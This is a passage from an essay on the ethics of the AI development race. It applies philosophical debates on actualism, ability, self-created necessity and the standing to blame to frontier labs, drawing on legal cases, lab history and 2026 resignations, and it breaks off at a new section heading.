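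Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they don't excuse the professor completely. They think he ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write the review. These claims would contradict each other if an obligation to do two things together always implied an obligation to do each of them, but they deny that it does. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, makes a similar point about steak sauce, which is good to have with a steak but not necessarily without one.

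They also explain how the professor could do everything he ought to do. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that reason to decline. So even for an actualist, the professor's laziness is not a circumstance outside his control.

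### A pause the lab would not keep

A lab might say it would abandon any pause once a rival gained ground. Its position would look like the professor's. Made-up scores for the outcomes show what each view implies.

| What the lab does | Value to the world |
|---|---|
| Pauses and keeps to it | 10 |
| Carries on at a steady pace | 4 |
| Pauses, then rushes to catch up | 2 |

The last outcome is the worst because the lab skips tests to regain its place, and other labs become less likely to trust the next pause. A possibilist would tell the lab to pause, while an actualist would tell it to carry on if it would in fact abandon a pause.

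But the lab can hardly be certain of that. *Probabilism*, a later proposal in the same debate, treats a free agent's future choices as open. One simple way to apply it is to assign a probability *p* to the lab keeping its pause. Pausing is then worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 4 whenever *p* is above a quarter. A lab with a one-in-three chance of keeping its pause should therefore pause, even though it will probably not keep it. The lab can also raise *p*, for example by binding itself with a public promise.

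The comparison with the professor may also favor the lab too much, because an abandoned pause may still be useful, unlike an unfinished book review. Engineers can fix faults during a pause of only a few weeks. If an abandoned pause were worth 5 points rather than 2, pausing would be better than carrying on whatever the value of *p*.

Even where the actualist argument works, it justifies less than the lab wants, because the professor who declines leaves the job to someone more reliable, while the lab that declines to pause goes on doing the dangerous thing itself. If the lab knows it could not keep to a pause, it has a reason to let someone else decide when it must stop, just as a driver who knows he will drink at a party has a reason to leave his car at home. Jackson and Pargetter would add that the lab still ought to pause and keep to it.

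A lab should also judge its caution and its racing by the same standard, so it cannot fairly treat its future caution as a choice and its future racing as a fixed fact. In his November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". People talk this way about conduct they control. If the public should judge Anthropic by what it could do, that includes keeping to a long pause. If they should instead judge Anthropic by what it would do under pressure, they should discount its promises of care as well.

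### Unable or unwilling

The lab might answer that commercial pressure makes a long pause impossible, so it isn't predicting a weakness of will. Most people accept that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so it matters what "cannot" means here.

Estlund proposes that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. On this account, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, because perseverance doesn't help, even though people sometimes draw it. Estlund also imagines Joe, who cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help him. Joe is still able to help, because he would succeed if he tried.

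People also say "I can't" when they mean that they can't bring themselves to do something. Estlund argues that this does not cancel a duty. For example, some men cannot stand being at a business meeting with a woman. Whoever arranges next week's meeting may need to plan around these men, but the men still have a duty not to shut women out.

Other philosophers think Estlund's test for ability is too easy to pass. It assumes that the person doesn't give up, but she may be unable to help giving up. The political theorist David Wiens (2016) argues in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that weak motivation can limit what justice demands of someone who has honestly tried to overcome it. He would ask whether she would tend to succeed if she tried repeatedly in good faith. Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, likewise argues that some failures of motivation are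 genuine inabilities, much like the limits of a person's intellect.

A frontier lab passes Estlund's test easily. If its directors ordered a pause and refused to relent, the training would stop. It probably passes Wiens's test too, since OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and chose for itself when to start again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after news of the first pause. A lab would have a better case if it had honestly attempted several long pauses and lost its staff or its money each time, but none has tried.

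Commercial pressure may well mean that a lab can't pause and stay at the frontier, or even in business. But the lab can still pause, because it would stop training models even if pausing bankrupted it. The threat of bankruptcy makes pausing very expensive, which may support a plea of special burden, like that of Cohen's surgeons, but not a plea of inability.

A lab under pressure to race is unable to stop only if its leaders could not end the work however hard they tried. This might be the case if creditors would respond to a halt by seizing the lab's chips and models and continuing the training, or if a government would take over the lab. Even then, the directors could refuse to help.

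Nothing the labs' leaders and staff said in 2026 suggests that the labs are in this position. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are strong motives for continuing, but a lab can resist them.

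Estlund notes that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face. If labs cannot bring themselves to pause while racing is so profitable, a government could pass a rule that makes racing less profitable. A lab that claims this weakness should therefore welcome the rule, even if the lab loses money by it.

### Who "we" are inside a company

Someone at a lab who says "we can't stop" may mean herself, the management or the whole company, and whether she can treat the lab's future choices as fixed can depend on which she means.

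If a researcher refuses to work on the next model, the lab can replace her. She cannot stop the training even by Estlund's generous test, because she would fail however long she kept trying. A chief executive can order a pause, but the board may dismiss him and appoint someone who restarts the work. The directors may depend on investors who can withhold money or vote for other directors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The directors had the formal power to remove him but could not make their decision last.

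So a person inside a lab can sometimes say truthfully that it will race whatever she does, but it doesn't follow that the lab cannot stop. A jury can convict a defendant even though no juror can do so alone. Similarly, a researcher cannot stop the training because her managers would replace her, and the chief executive cannot because the directors would replace him. Each is constrained by what other people in the same company would choose to do. Together, those choices are the company's own choice, so they cannot also be an obstacle to it.

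A single lab has less excuse than the industry for treating its future choices as fixed. Its board can make decisions that bind the whole organization, and its managers' job is to carry them out. Rival labs have no common authority that could order them all to slow down, and each may doubt what the others will do.

Investors are a harder case because they may seem to be outsiders. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November in the largest initial offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so many of its owners have probably never met anyone who works there. Its managers may feel that shareholders' demands are outside the company's control. But shareholders act through the company's own votes, so if they insist on racing for profit, the company is racing for profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form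 that requires directors to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, so its directors cannot say that the law makes them put profit first.

A chief executive who expects the board to overrule him can still order the pause, so that the directors have to reverse it and explain why. If he holds back because he fears a more reckless successor, he faces George's choice, and he should have evidence about who would replace him.

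### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon was in the researcher's position. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage in training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 in objection to the race itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

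Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He was judging Anthropic by what it would do later, as an actualist judges Procrastinate, and this was reasonable because he had so little control over the company. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people inside a lab may be too quick to believe predictions that seem to justify hurrying.

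The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their institution is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Umoh applies this to Coxon in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, noting that staying offers access and influence, while leaving brings the freedom to speak publicly. But the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to tell principled dissent from an attempt to clear their own names.

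Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. His exit probably did little to slow Anthropic, since the company could hire someone else, but it did much more to draw attention. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of his first post by 13 September, compared with 6 million for the post in which Jan Leike, a safety researcher, explained his resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

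paddo credits the difference to the people who stayed. Hubinger, the alignment lead, replied that "Jacob is correct here", and Marks wrote that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were. Readers could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer, but it was harder to dismiss the people still doing the work. So his exit gave their voice an audience, and their voice made his warning more credible.

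Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the former Anthropic researcher produced no documents and named no project that a regulator could shut down. This is a fair criticism of him as a whistleblower. But he was objecting mainly to something the labs were doing openly, and he suggested in one post that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

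Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they agree about the danger. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer. If their replacements would be slightly less able, Coxon's departure slows the race a little, but Hubinger's would weaken the safety research.

Hubinger's reason for staying at Anthropic is harder to extend to Anthropic itself. He wrote that the company was "trying its best". An alignment researcher who cannot stop the company may well be doing his best by improving its safety work. The company has more options, including a pause, so doing its best requires more of it.

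People who quit one lab sometimes stay in the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, as Huamani (2026) notes, and went on to build one of its strongest competitors. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei can largely decide what Coxon had to treat as a fact about Anthropic. paddo complains that Amodei gave up nothing and changed nothing by agreeing. That is a little harsh, since the day before, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, whether or not its rivals did the same. Such evaluators can check whether a lab keeps to a slower pace, but they don't slow it down, and Amodei left limits on speed to joint action.

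In his resignation thread, Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That prediction is probably correct for any one researcher, but he was asking all of them, and more than a thousand lab employees had already signed the July statement on pacing. If enough of them refused to work on faster models, the prediction might turn out to be wrong. They may not have this power for long, because the labs are handing more of the research to AI.

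## Necessity that one has helped to create

Suppose that a lab today has no acceptable alternative to racing, because a reckless rival would take the lead if the lab slowed. The lab might then plead necessity, like a hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard. The hiker's plea sounds weaker if he ignored the forecast, and it would sound weaker still if he had somehow started the blizzard. Lawyers have long dealt with self-created necessity, in which someone has no acceptable alternative partly because of what he did earlier.

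### Joe drives Jane to hospital

DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, describes a case adapted from one he argued as a prosecutor in Massachusetts. A couple, Joe and Jane, come home after a night of heavy drinking, and Jane ends up with a deep head wound. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle. He says he bumped into her and she fell against a glass table. Jane is losing a lot of blood, and Joe can't find a phone or get help from a neighbour, so, still drunk, he drives her to hospital. Prosecutors charge him with drunk driving as well as assault. He answers the driving charge by pleading necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm.

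The real driver lost because he failed to show that he had no lawful way to get help. But if Joe had no other way, can he still plead necessity when he stabbed her himself?

Most American jurisdictions that have considered the question would deny the necessity defence to a defendant who helped create the emergency. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws on which many states have drawn, takes a middle course. Under section 3.02(2), a defendant who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the defence only for crimes that require no more than that degree of fault. (A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk he should have noticed.) So a man who recklessly starts a fire, and then burns down a neighbour's barn to stop it spreading, could be guilty of recklessly destroying the barn but not of deliberately destroying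 it.

The section doesn't mention people who create an emergency on purpose. Read literally, it would let them keep a defence that careless people lose, so DeGirolami thinks courts should read it as denying them the defence too.

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar whose 1985 article most others have followed, found several faults in the Code's rule. The rule leaves unclear what the defendant must have been reckless about. If a spark from a faulty exhaust starts a forest fire, is it enough that the driver knew the exhaust was faulty, or must he have foreseen that it might burn down a town? The rule also discourages the person who started the fire from fighting it, although everyone else wants him to. Oddly, if a stranger helps him cut an illegal firebreak, the stranger has a defence and he doesn't, though they are doing the same work.

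Robinson's solution was to judge the two acts separately. Joe's drive is justified because it does more good than harm, but the state should punish him for the stabbing. Robinson made an exception for "grand schemers", such as someone who starts a forest fire to have an excuse for burning the land in its path. The schemer is guilty because he started the fire with that plan, even though burning the firebreak was justified once the fire spread.

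DeGirolami argues that this exception doesn't fit the rest of Robinson's theory. If an act is justified whenever it does more good than harm, the schemer's motive shouldn't matter, and Robinson has to treat him as if he had only attempted a crime that he actually carried out. Under Robinson's general rule, Joe would also keep his defence to the driving charge even if this was the fifth night in a row he had beaten Jane. DeGirolami concludes that what came before affects whether the later act was justified at all. Joe's drive may be right when considered alone, but it is less justified once we know that he stabbed her.

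He therefore proposes a presumption. If a defendant's deliberate or reckless crime directly caused the emergency, the defendant loses the defence unless he produces some evidence that he did not commit the crime, that it did not directly cause the emergency, or that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he chose. The prosecution would then have to disprove his justification beyond reasonable doubt. Unlike the Code, this proposal spares people who were merely negligent, and it restores the defence when the emergency is grave enough. Jane's life probably outweighs the harm of a short drunken drive on a quiet road, so Joe might overcome the presumption even if he was guilty.

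### When a state pleads necessity

In August 1914 the German chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium by telling parliament that necessity knows no law. International lawyers have been wary of the plea since. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation. Article 25(2)(b) rules out the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The commission explained that the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral.

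The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in 1997, in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly to save money. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, decided three months later to suspend it, and eventually abandoned it. Hungary said the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the river plain.

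The judges found that these dangers were uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as by treating the river water, even if that cost more. They added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had been real, because Hungary "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about". It had presumably understood the known risks when it signed the treaty, and had since asked both to slow the work down and to speed it up. They also said that a state is not the sole judge of whether its plea meets the conditions. Hungary wanted to leave a project it had come to fear, whereas the labs plead necessity to continue with one. But a lab that joined the race after warning about races would find it just as hard to present the danger as a surprise.

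Two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about whether Argentina had contributed too much to its own economic crisis to plead necessity. When the economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, the government stopped gas companies from setting their prices in dollars. CMS and LG&E, two American investors in those companies, brought claims under the same treaty. In 2005 the CMS tribunal accepted that some causes came from abroad, but found that government policies from the 1990s onwards had contributed significantly, which was one of its reasons for rejecting the plea. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal saw no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed, and excused it from liability for a period of almost seventeen months, mainly under an emergency clause in the treaty itself.

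Both tribunals thought that a state could not cause its own emergency and then rely on it. They disagreed more about the evidence and who had to provide it, since the LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina was at fault. In *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, Diamond (2021) thinks this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He finds that only one other tribunal, in a case brought by the company Urbaser, cleared Argentina of contributing to the crisis. The rulings he surveys apply very different thresholds for contribution.

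| Case | What counts as contributing |
|---|---|
| Enron (the strictest reading that a review committee considered) | Any causal link, however small or blameless |
| Impregilo | Policies that substantially helped cause the crisis, even if nobody intended it |
| National Grid | Policies that gave the crisis fertile ground, and conduct that then made it worse |
| Urbaser | Acts directed at what became the emergency, or policies that the state must have known would cause one |

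Diamond argues that in a pandemic almost no state could show that it had not contributed. If any causal link were enough, the same would be true of the AI race, because everyone who has published a useful paper on machine learning would be disqualified. Under the Urbaser test, a lab would lose the plea only if it had aimed at a race or must have known that its conduct would produce one.

A state whose plea of necessity succeeds may still have to pay for the damage, since Article 27 leaves that question open. Hungary accepted that it would owe its partner compensation even if it had acted out of necessity, and the CMS tribunal took the same view of Argentina. The LG&E tribunal, however, made the investors bear their losses for the period of the emergency. At least four states have pleaded necessity against investors, and according to *Investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases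 of necessity*, the investors argued every time that they should be compensated even if the plea succeeded.

### Three ways to judge Joe

These legal rules suggest three moral positions. Suppose that Joe did stab Jane, and that driving drunk is the only way to save her.

The harshest position is that Joe forfeits the plea, so his drive is simply another offence. This explains why he would seem shameless if he asked for credit for saving Jane. But while forfeiture may limit what Joe can say in his own defence, it can't be right about what he should do. If the drive is wrong, he ought to leave Jane to bleed, which nobody believes. The law may even punish him for leaving her. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2002 that two people who had accidentally started a warehouse fire, and left without reporting it, could face manslaughter charges over the deaths of six firefighters. As DeGirolami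 notes, the judges held that someone who creates a grave danger has a duty to relieve it.

Robinson judges the drive and the stabbing separately, so Joe is right to drive but must still answer for the stabbing. That seems fair, and it can also explain what he owes to other people. If he hits a cyclist on the way to hospital, he owes the cyclist more than an innocent driver would, because he created the emergency by stabbing Jane.

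The most forgiving position holds that history is irrelevant and only the best available choice matters. It gives the right answer about whether somebody should drive Jane to hospital. But even someone who cares only about the future should want to know what Joe did, because it is evidence of what he will do next. A sober neighbour who turns up with a car should take Jane, and should be suspicious if Joe insists that only he can be trusted to drive.

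Judging the stabbing and the drive separately seems the best of these positions, but it works because the stabbing is over before the drive begins. Suppose instead that Joe stabs Jane every Saturday and drives her to hospital that night. After a few weeks, people would care less about whether each drive was justified than about keeping him away from her.

The labs' conduct looks more like this repeated pattern. When a lab releases a model to keep up with its rivals, it gives them a reason to hurry, and their hurry gives it a reason to release the next one. The lab therefore helps create the necessity it later uses as a defense. So it cannot accept responsibility only for having helped to start the race and treat its present speed as a separate, innocent act.

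### How the labs came to race

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build general AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. That December they launched OpenAI as a non-profit and became its co-chairs.

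Altman's email already contained the two main parts of the race argument: a prediction that AI was coming and a judgement that another builder would be better than Google. Altman did not discuss in it how Google might respond to a competitor. OpenAI's leaders later considered this, and in the company's 2018 charter they worried that the last stages of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

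In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and within ten weeks the company had announced its own chatbot. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

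Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed a public letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. That same month he incorporated xAI, which he presented as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. In 2024 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence, whose founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Amadori and colleagues record.

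People who distrusted the existing labs kept founding new ones in response. Each new lab may have been more careful than those its founders distrusted, but it also added to the "others" who would build AI anyway, which made the race argument more convincing to the next founders.

The labs' descriptions of what the leaders would gain may have added to the pressure to race. In a pitch to investors that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far this looks wrong, since Chinese developers remain close behind. But the prediction gave anyone who believed it a strong reason to hurry, and Anthropic's competitors could read about the pitch in newspapers.

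### Rules that labs opposed

Hungary lost partly because it had other ways to deal with the danger. An obvious alternative to racing is a common rule, and some of the labs helped to prevent or weaken such rules.

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, so that general-purpose systems would not automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

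OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, citing competition with China. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also became a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that launched that summer with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Anthropic took the other side, supporting a narrower California law in 2025 and giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

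A lab can oppose a bill without causing a race. SB 1047 set no limit on speed, and OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. A company can reasonably oppose a badly written bill even if it wants regulation. But overriding state laws when there was no federal law to replace them would have left the labs with fewer common rules. A lab that asked Washington to do this can hardly claim it had no part in the absence of rules. Anthropic has a better record on this issue, although it is open to other criticisms.

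### What the labs can say in their defence

The race might have happened without any particular lab. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and anyone could use it. Meta put a language model called Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, but withdrew the public demo after three days of criticism. If OpenAI had never existed, some other company would probably have had a popular chatbot within a few years. So OpenAI can plausibly say it hastened the race rather than created it. This reduces its contribution but doesn't remove it, because the extra years would have been useful.

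Anthropic can point to an occasion when it held back. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It first offered Claude to the public in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, it gave up a chance to lead the market, and OpenAI set off the rush instead. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only several months after Anthropic trained Claude, so Anthropic's restraint could have delayed the rush by months at most.

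That episode supports the claim that someone else will do it nearly as fast. It also shows that a lab can wait and survive, since Anthropic later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. But Anthropic waited when it was a small company with no product, and that does not explain why it must be among the leaders now. It has since withdrawn a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind.

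A late entrant can say that it did not start the race. The CMS tribunal heard a similar point about Argentina, where no single government had caused the crisis, but it held the state responsible because a new government takes over the obligations of the old one. A new company does not take over its rivals' obligations, so xAI should not have to answer for what Google did in 2015. But unlike Argentina's new presidents, who had to govern the economy they were given, the founders of a new AI lab chose to enter the race. International law has a stricter rule for such cases, under which a state that has accepted the risk of an unforeseen event cannot use it as an excuse. The rule applies to events that make an obligation impossible to keep, rather than to necessity.

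The founders of the later labs had also taken part in the race before starting those labs. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. Some of Anthropic's leaders had been in the race for years before the company joined it. One of them, Dario Amodei, led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and the success of those models persuaded much of the industry that larger models would keep getting better.

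### Dividing the responsibility

When several labs contribute to a race, asking what would have happened without each of them can clear them all. In Parfit's example, two people shoot the same man, and either shot alone would have killed him, so this test clears both. The American mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a better method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and it can also divide harms. Each lab's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

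The invented numbers below measure the harm in months of safety research lost. In one case, a second lab makes a race worse, and in the other, either lab alone would have done all the damage.

| Who races | Months lost if the second lab adds to the harm | Months lost if either lab is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 10 | 20 |
| Only B | 4 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

If the second lab adds to the harm, A adds 10 months when it joins first and 16 when it joins second, so its share is the average, 13. B adds 4 when it joins first and 10 when it joins second, so its share is 7. If either lab is enough to cause the full harm, whichever joins first adds 20 months and the other adds nothing, so each has a share of 10. Both labs can then truthfully say that stopping alone would have saved no time, but each is still responsible for half of the loss. These shares do not depend on who actually joined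 first, so joining late does not reduce a lab's share.

But someone can cause harm without being at fault for it. Google's 2017 paper may have done more to make the race possible than any single product, yet its authors could hardly have known what would follow. OpenAI released ChatGPT after warning about competitive races in its own charter, although its staff did not expect the product to be so popular. If they should have realized that rivals would respond, the release looks more like recklessness than bad luck. Nadella's remarks suggest that he wanted Google to respond, but he made them after the fact and was probably thinking about search engines rather than superintelligence.

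The method has two practical problems. Nobody knows how many months were lost because of any one lab, and the shares depend on whom we include. If we add Nvidia, the investors and the American and Chinese governments, each lab's share will probably shrink even though its conduct is the same. It is probably safer to ask, as international lawyers do, whether a lab's contribution was substantial. OpenAI's surely was, and Google's probably was too. Anthropic's probably was as well, at least once Claude was competing with ChatGPT for customers. xAI's contribution is harder to judge, because the race was already fast when it joined.

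A lab that has contributed substantially to the race may still be able to plead necessity. Under a New York statute reprinted in the casebook chapter *Affirmative Defenses*, someone who starts a fight cannot claim self-defence unless he withdraws, makes his withdrawal clear to his opponent, and the opponent carries on regardless. People who agree to fight each other normally lose the defence too. The labs never agreed to race, but each joined knowing that the others would respond. To meet the statute's conditions for an aggressor, a lab would have to slow down first, visibly to its rivals, and speed up again only if they kept going. Most of the labs have instead offered to slow down once everyone else does.

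## Standing to blame rivals and to call for a slowdown

A lab that offers to slow down once everyone else does usually also warns that AI could escape human control, hints that its competitors are careless, and asks governments to restrain the whole industry. Critics often reply that a company building the technology at full speed is in no position to say these things. They are questioning its standing, meaning its entitlement to say something, rather than whether it is right. Similarly, a burglar who tells his neighbours that burglary is wrong is right, but they may not accept the criticism from him.

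### Two ways to silence a critic

Most philosophical work on standing is about blame. G. A. Cohen took up the subject in "Casting the First Stone" (2006), after hearing Israel's ambassador to Britain condemn Palestinian attacks on civilians. He asked whether the ambassador was the right person to make that condemnation, leaving aside whether it was correct.

Someone facing criticism can deny the act, or admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. Cohen was interested in a third response, which is to challenge the critic, as in "Look who's talking." For example, Shapiro asks Goldstein why he didn't come to the club last night, and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed two evenings last week. Even if Goldstein should have come, the complaint loses its force unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference.

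They may also say "You're involved in it yourself." A Nazi officer who orders a soldier to commit a crime, on pain of death, cannot condemn him for obeying, even if the soldier should have refused and died. Everyone else can still condemn the soldier. Cohen thought that critics could lose standing in the same way by selling a wrongdoer the weapons or leaving him no reasonable alternative.

If Anthropic blamed OpenAI for racing, OpenAI could give both replies, saying that Anthropic races too and that Anthropic's speed is one reason for OpenAI's. The second reply, the charge of involvement, is harder to escape, because a lab might be more careful than its rival in every way and still have helped to make the rival hurry. Neither reply would work against someone with no part in the race, such as a retired nurse who thinks both companies are reckless.

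Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that these objections, which Cohen treated as separate, are really the same. He imagines Jonas, a commander at a death camp who secretly opposes the Nazis and keeps his post to save as many prisoners as he can. Jonas hears rumours of an escape and has to send someone to check the fence, so he picks the soldier who seems most likely to let the prisoners go. The soldier raises the alarm, and the prisoners die. Jonas gave the order, yet he can surely blame the soldier for obeying it. An ordinary commander could not, because he wanted the prisoners caught. On this view, a critic's involvement removes his standing only when it shows that he doesn't care about the value he appeals to.

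Anthropic's account of itself is a little like Jonas's, since the company says it takes part in a dangerous race to make the race safer. If that is true, its involvement doesn't by itself stop it from blaming a reckless rival. But Jonas does everything he can for the prisoners short of giving himself away. A lab that wants to use his defence has to show that it goes no faster than it must to make the race safer. Outsiders can't see the lab's intentions any better than the soldier could see Jonas's, so good intentions won't settle the question.

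The philosopher Matt King thinks critics' involvement in what they criticize can weaken their standing to blame, even when they have done nothing wrong. In his example, Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to an ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks Charlie was free to choose the restaurant but is now badly placed to complain. Todd answers that the choice shows how little Charlie cared about Linus's diet. On either view, a lab that releases an impressive model and then scolds its competitors for hurrying is in much the same position as Charlie.

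### What the hypocrite has lost

Suppose Jeff and Kate both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for cheating. Although his accusation is true, Fritz and Miller argue in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* that he lacks standing to blame her, because he is disposed to blame other people for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. On their view, if he felt remorse and blamed himself as well, he could blame Kate despite having cheated.

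Fritz and Miller then argue that this unfairness makes him lose the right to blame. They hold that everyone's right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons. Someone who blames others for a wrong but exempts himself rejects that equality with respect to that wrong, and by rejecting the basis of his right he forfeits it. They need this last step to answer Macalester Bell, who points out that people who blame in mean, petty or arrogant ways still keep their right to blame.

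That step is also the weakest. A thief ignores the rules of property but still owns his coat. Arrogance also seems to reject the equality of persons about as thoroughly as hypocrisy does, so it is hard to see why only the hypocrite should forfeit anything.

Todd argues instead that people have standing to blame if and only if they are committed to the values that condemn the act, which means at least endorsing those values and having some motivation to act on them. He describes a man who left his wife and baby at 25 to see the world, and later returned and became a devoted father. At 45, the man is furious to hear of another young father leaving his family in the same way. Todd thinks the man is entitled to be furious, although he can't honestly say that he has no idea how anyone could do such a thing.

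In *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, Snedegar contrasts accounts like these, which look for a fault in the critic, with accounts that require the critic to be better than the person he blames. He defends the second kind with an example of two colleagues who have each told one lie to get out of a tedious job. Both feel guilty and mean to do better. If one indignantly blames the other, he isn't exempting himself, and a single lie hardly proves that he doesn't care about honesty. The other can still tell him to get off her back, because he did the same thing yesterday. She couldn't say that if she lied every week, so the critic's standing depends on her record as well as his own.

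Being better in this sense concerns one norm at a time, and a critic may be better because he breaks that norm less often or only under greater pressure. Snedegar also limits his claim to hostile blame, which he thinks involves demanding that the wrongdoer express remorse to the critic. A critic who is no better can't demand remorse, but he can usually still criticize more gently.

| Account | What costs a critic standing | What a lab would have to show before blaming a rival for racing |
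|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Miller | Blaming others but not oneself for the same wrong | That it blames itself as readily |
| Todd | Lacking commitment to the value | That concern about the danger affects how fast it goes |
| Snedegar | Being no better than the person blamed | That it races less than the rival does |

Some people at the labs could meet the requirement in the top row. When Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, he included his own employer. But if that admission were enough, a company could keep its standing without changing anything else. The other two requirements are more demanding because they concern what the lab does.

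A lab may also have standing to blame a rival for one thing but not another. Given the two companies' records on state AI laws, Anthropic can fairly blame OpenAI for opposing regulation, but has a much weaker claim to blame it for how fast it develops AI.

In a later paper, *Let's See You Do Better*, Todd extends the comparison to criticism of every kind. He argues that you may criticize someone by some standard only if you do better by it yourself. When Dan sneers at the dragon Lucy has drawn in art class, she can tell him to draw a better one. An obvious objection is that film critics can judge films without making any. Todd answers with Charlie, a teacher who tells his friend Pavel, a professional kitchen fitter, that the doors Pavel has hung aren't straight. Charlie couldn't hang them any better, but his real complaint is that Pavel is passing off poor work as professional, which Charlie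 doesn't do.

This answer is a bit strained, but it gives a sensible result for AI. The nurse can criticize a lab without having trained a safer model. She objects that the lab puts strangers in danger, which she does not do. Another lab is more like Dan, because it is drawing a dragon of its own.

### "You would have done the same"

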